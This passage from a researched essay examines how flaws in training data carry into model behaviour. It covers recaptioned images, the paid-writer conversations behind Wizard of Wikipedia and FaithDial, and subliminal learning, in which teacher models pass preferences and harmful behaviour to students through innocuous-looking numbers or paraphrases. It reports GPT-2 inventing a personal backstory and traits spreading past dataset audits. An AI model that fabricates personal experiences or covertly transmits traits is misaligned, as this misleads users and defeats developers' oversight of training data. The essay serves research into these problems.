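It is less clear which property of the new captions helped. They describe what is visible, but they also resemble the test prompts, which are plain descriptions too. Segalis and colleagues partly distinguished these effects by training on the short and detailed captions separately. The short captions were closer to the test prompts, but they increased how often the requested objects appeared only from 80.9 to 82.0 percent. The detailed ones raised it to 86.2 percent, so resemblance to the prompts can't explain that gain. It may well explain why the short captions improved FID almost as much as the mixture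 of both kinds, although they were only about half as long as the alt text.

Rewriting can also lose facts that the original writer knew. The alt text for one motorcycle photo names a 2013 Ducati Monster and then advertises bedroom furniture. The new short caption leaves out the furniture but calls the motorcycle a Benelli, a different make. Whoever wrote the page probably knew what the motorcycle was, while the captioning model had to infer it from the photo.

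Recaptioning has since become common. *RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in training image generators and models that interpret images, but finds that model-written captions still contain errors and leave out details. Its method generates an image from the caption, compares it with the original and corrects the caption where the two differ. After two rounds, the share of questions about the images that could be answered correctly from Qwen2-VL's captions rose from 42 to 59 percent. A model trained on the captions can still learn the remaining errors, although these no longer come from a web page author's purpose.

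### Conversations that people were paid to write

Designers who commission new text can choose the instructions, but the writers follow all of them, including ones that later users of the data might not want. For *Wizard of Wikipedia* (2018), Dinan, Roller and colleagues paid pairs of people to chat. One played a curious learner, while the other, the "wizard", saw passages from Wikipedia and could base replies on them. The researchers told wizards not to simply repeat the passages and to present their knowledge in a fun and engaging way.

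When a learner who was afraid of sharks asked one wizard about surfing, the wizard replied, "I absolutely love to surf". That was a good answer under the instructions, but it became a problem when developers used the conversations to train systems that should say only what a passage supports. Although the text was collected rather than found, its writers' purpose suited the new task as poorly as that of many found texts.

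*On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022) measured the mismatch. Two linguists checked 200 of the wizards' replies against their passages, then 200 replies from each of three models trained on the conversations. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained unsupported content, and the percentage that the passage supported but that were uncooperative, for instance because they ignored the other speaker's question.

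| Writer | Unsupported | Supported but uncooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Paid wizards | 62.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 3.6 |
| DoHA, which processes the passage separately | 68.5 | 7.1 |
| CTRL, a GPT-2 steered toward the passage | 36.0 | 42.0 |

About half of the wizards' unsupported replies shared opinions, feelings or personal experiences, and GPT-2 learned to produce similar replies. When asked about cinematography, it generated a reply in which the speaker was studying the subject and had been taking photographs for over 15 years. A person can use such a story to keep a conversation going, but the story is false when a program generates it, and it is a clear case of carry-over.

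GPT-2 produced unsupported content even more often than the wizards did. One possible reason is that the researchers had the models choose only among the most likely tokens, which can make a habit found in most of the training text even more common in the output. Dziri and colleagues propose other causes but did not test them. One is that a model may give the highest probability to a correct reply but fail to sample it.

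CTRL illustrates the risk of suppressing a mark without providing better examples. Its training discouraged pronouns such as "I" and rewarded overlap with the passage. The model invented much less, but often copied large parts of the passage regardless of what the other person had said.

Training on better examples avoided this trade-off. For *FaithDial* (2022), Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues hired workers to edit about 5,600 of the conversations so that the wizard's replies stuck to the passages. In the edited version, the surfing wizard explains that it is a bot and can't surf, then says something about surfers. Human evaluators found unsupported claims in 55.8 percent of replies from a T5 model trained on the original conversations, and in 23.2 percent from one trained on the edited conversations. The model trained on the edited conversations also scored higher for cooperation, at 3.63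 out of 4 compared with 2.97.

Besides the wizards' replies, the workers edited 28 percent of the learners' turns to keep the conversations coherent, and the edited training set was only about a third the size of the original. The test conversations also came from the edited set, which might have put the model trained on the originals at a disadvantage. But when the researchers tested both models on the original conversations, the rates were similar to those on the edited ones, at 48.0 and 24.2 percent.

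However, faulty targets don't account for all of the unsupported content in the model's output. In a checked sample, only 5.6 percent of the edited replies had unsupported content, about a quarter of the rate for the model trained on them.

### Traits passed on by model-written text

Developers now often use models to rewrite text, including for pretraining, as the K2 Team did for K2-V2. Rephrasing a forum post can keep its facts while removing the "Edit:" and the request for advice. To test whether rephrasing removes such marks, developers would have to pretrain one copy of a model on the original text and another on the rephrased text, then count the marks in each copy's output. Higher benchmark scores would not be enough evidence, since clearer formatting or more variety could also raise them.

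The rewriting model also introduces its own habits into the text. GPT-3.5, instructed only to describe what had changed in Wikipedia edits, also gave reasons for the changes, and GPT-OSS ended programming exercises with "Good luck!" Developers can find such additions by reading the text, but models can also pass on traits that no reader would notice.

In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a "teacher" model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. According to a summary in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), students named owls as their favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the untrained model did. Harmful behavior spread in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

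Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when the teacher and student shared a base model, which limits what the result implies about found text. It gives no reason to think that a person who loves owls could pass on that preference to a model through a list of numbers. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in April 2026, the mechanism is still unclear and the traits tested were simple.

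Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences, which are closer to rephrased web text. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love an animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects such as microscopes. A second model discarded paraphrases that changed the meaning, and a keyword filter removed mentions of the animal. They trained one copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and another on paraphrases by a teacher without that instruction.

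The copy trained by the dolphin-loving teacher named dolphins 19.1 points more often than the other copy did. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles and under 3 points for elephants and wolves, and it was not statistically significant for owls. When the sentences insulted dolphins, for example by calling them vicious bullies, the difference for dolphins was still 18.1 points, so text hostile to dolphins passed on a preference for them.

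If this happens in real rephrasing, a dataset audit could not catch it, because every sentence would look fine. Developers would have to track which model wrote the text and test that model for unwanted traits.

There is some doubt about how often subliminal learning happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied open models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. Earlier experiments on open models had used LoRA, a form of training that takes little compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and learns a small addition to them. Nief and colleagues varied the size of this addition and found that the effect was strongest at medium sizes. When they trained all of the model's parameters instead, the effect disappeared.

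The effect also depended on the opening instructions. Before training on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers about favorite animals. After training, this rose to as much as 50.4 percent, but only when the test used the same opening instructions as the training, which told the model that it was Qwen. With no opening instructions, the figure was about 13 percent.

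Pretraining changes all of a model's parameters and seldom uses fixed opening instructions, so these results suggest that rephrased pretraining text carries less risk than the owl experiment implies. The question is not settled, because Gisler and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 nano through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI does not disclose its training method.

### Whether later training removes the marks

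Researchers can test the fourth premise, that later training does not remove the marks, by changing the order of training. They train one model on flawed text and then on improved text, and compare it with a model trained only on the improved text. If the first model shows a habit from the flawed text more often, the habit has persisted through the later training.

*FaithDial* includes this comparison. Raters judged that a T5 model trained on the original conversations and then on the edited ones gave unsupported replies 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 23.2 percent for one trained only on the edited ones. Their ratings showed no sign that the earlier training had left a lasting habit. An automatic classifier did find slightly more unsupported replies from two other models when they had trained on the original conversations first (7.2 compared with 5.8 percent for GPT-2, and 8.2 compared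 with 5.6 percent for DialoGPT).

This is good evidence against the fourth premise, but the conditions were favorable because the edited replies showed the model what to write in the same kinds of situation in which the wizards had made things up.

Flores and Cohan had less success with a model that had already trained on XSum. They trained it again on only the XSum pairs in which a program found no unsupported names, numbers or dates. Such details still appeared in 69.3 percent of its summaries, compared with 76.9 percent when the second round used all the pairs. Most of these errors may have remained because filtering only removes bad examples, while editing also shows a model what to write in their place.

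However, this experiment had no model trained only on the cleaned pairs, so it cannot separate a persistent habit from other causes. The program also flagged any detail missing from the article, even if the detail was true.

Chatbots and other finished assistants get far more later training than these models did, and the evidence about them is mixed. Models trained on human feedback wrote better summaries than the Reddit users' own TL;DRs, and instruction training stopped GPT-3 from following a summary with a reading-exercise question. But in 2025, popular chatbots wrote file servers with a flaw that had circulated in public code since 2010. These results fit the idea that later training removes the habits its graders notice and leaves the others, although the researchers could not trace the flaw to particular training text.

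An assistant's habits may also come from later training. The open model Tulu 3 became much less faithful to documents it disagreed with, but only after training on preference labels. To find where a habit began, developers therefore need to compare versions of a model from before and after each stage.

They also need to test a model in more than one setting. The Qwen model's preference for wolves nearly vanished when the researchers removed the opening instructions, though the model had not changed. Similarly, a habit learned from forum posts might not appear when an assistant answers a typical user, but might return when someone asks it to continue a Reddit thread.
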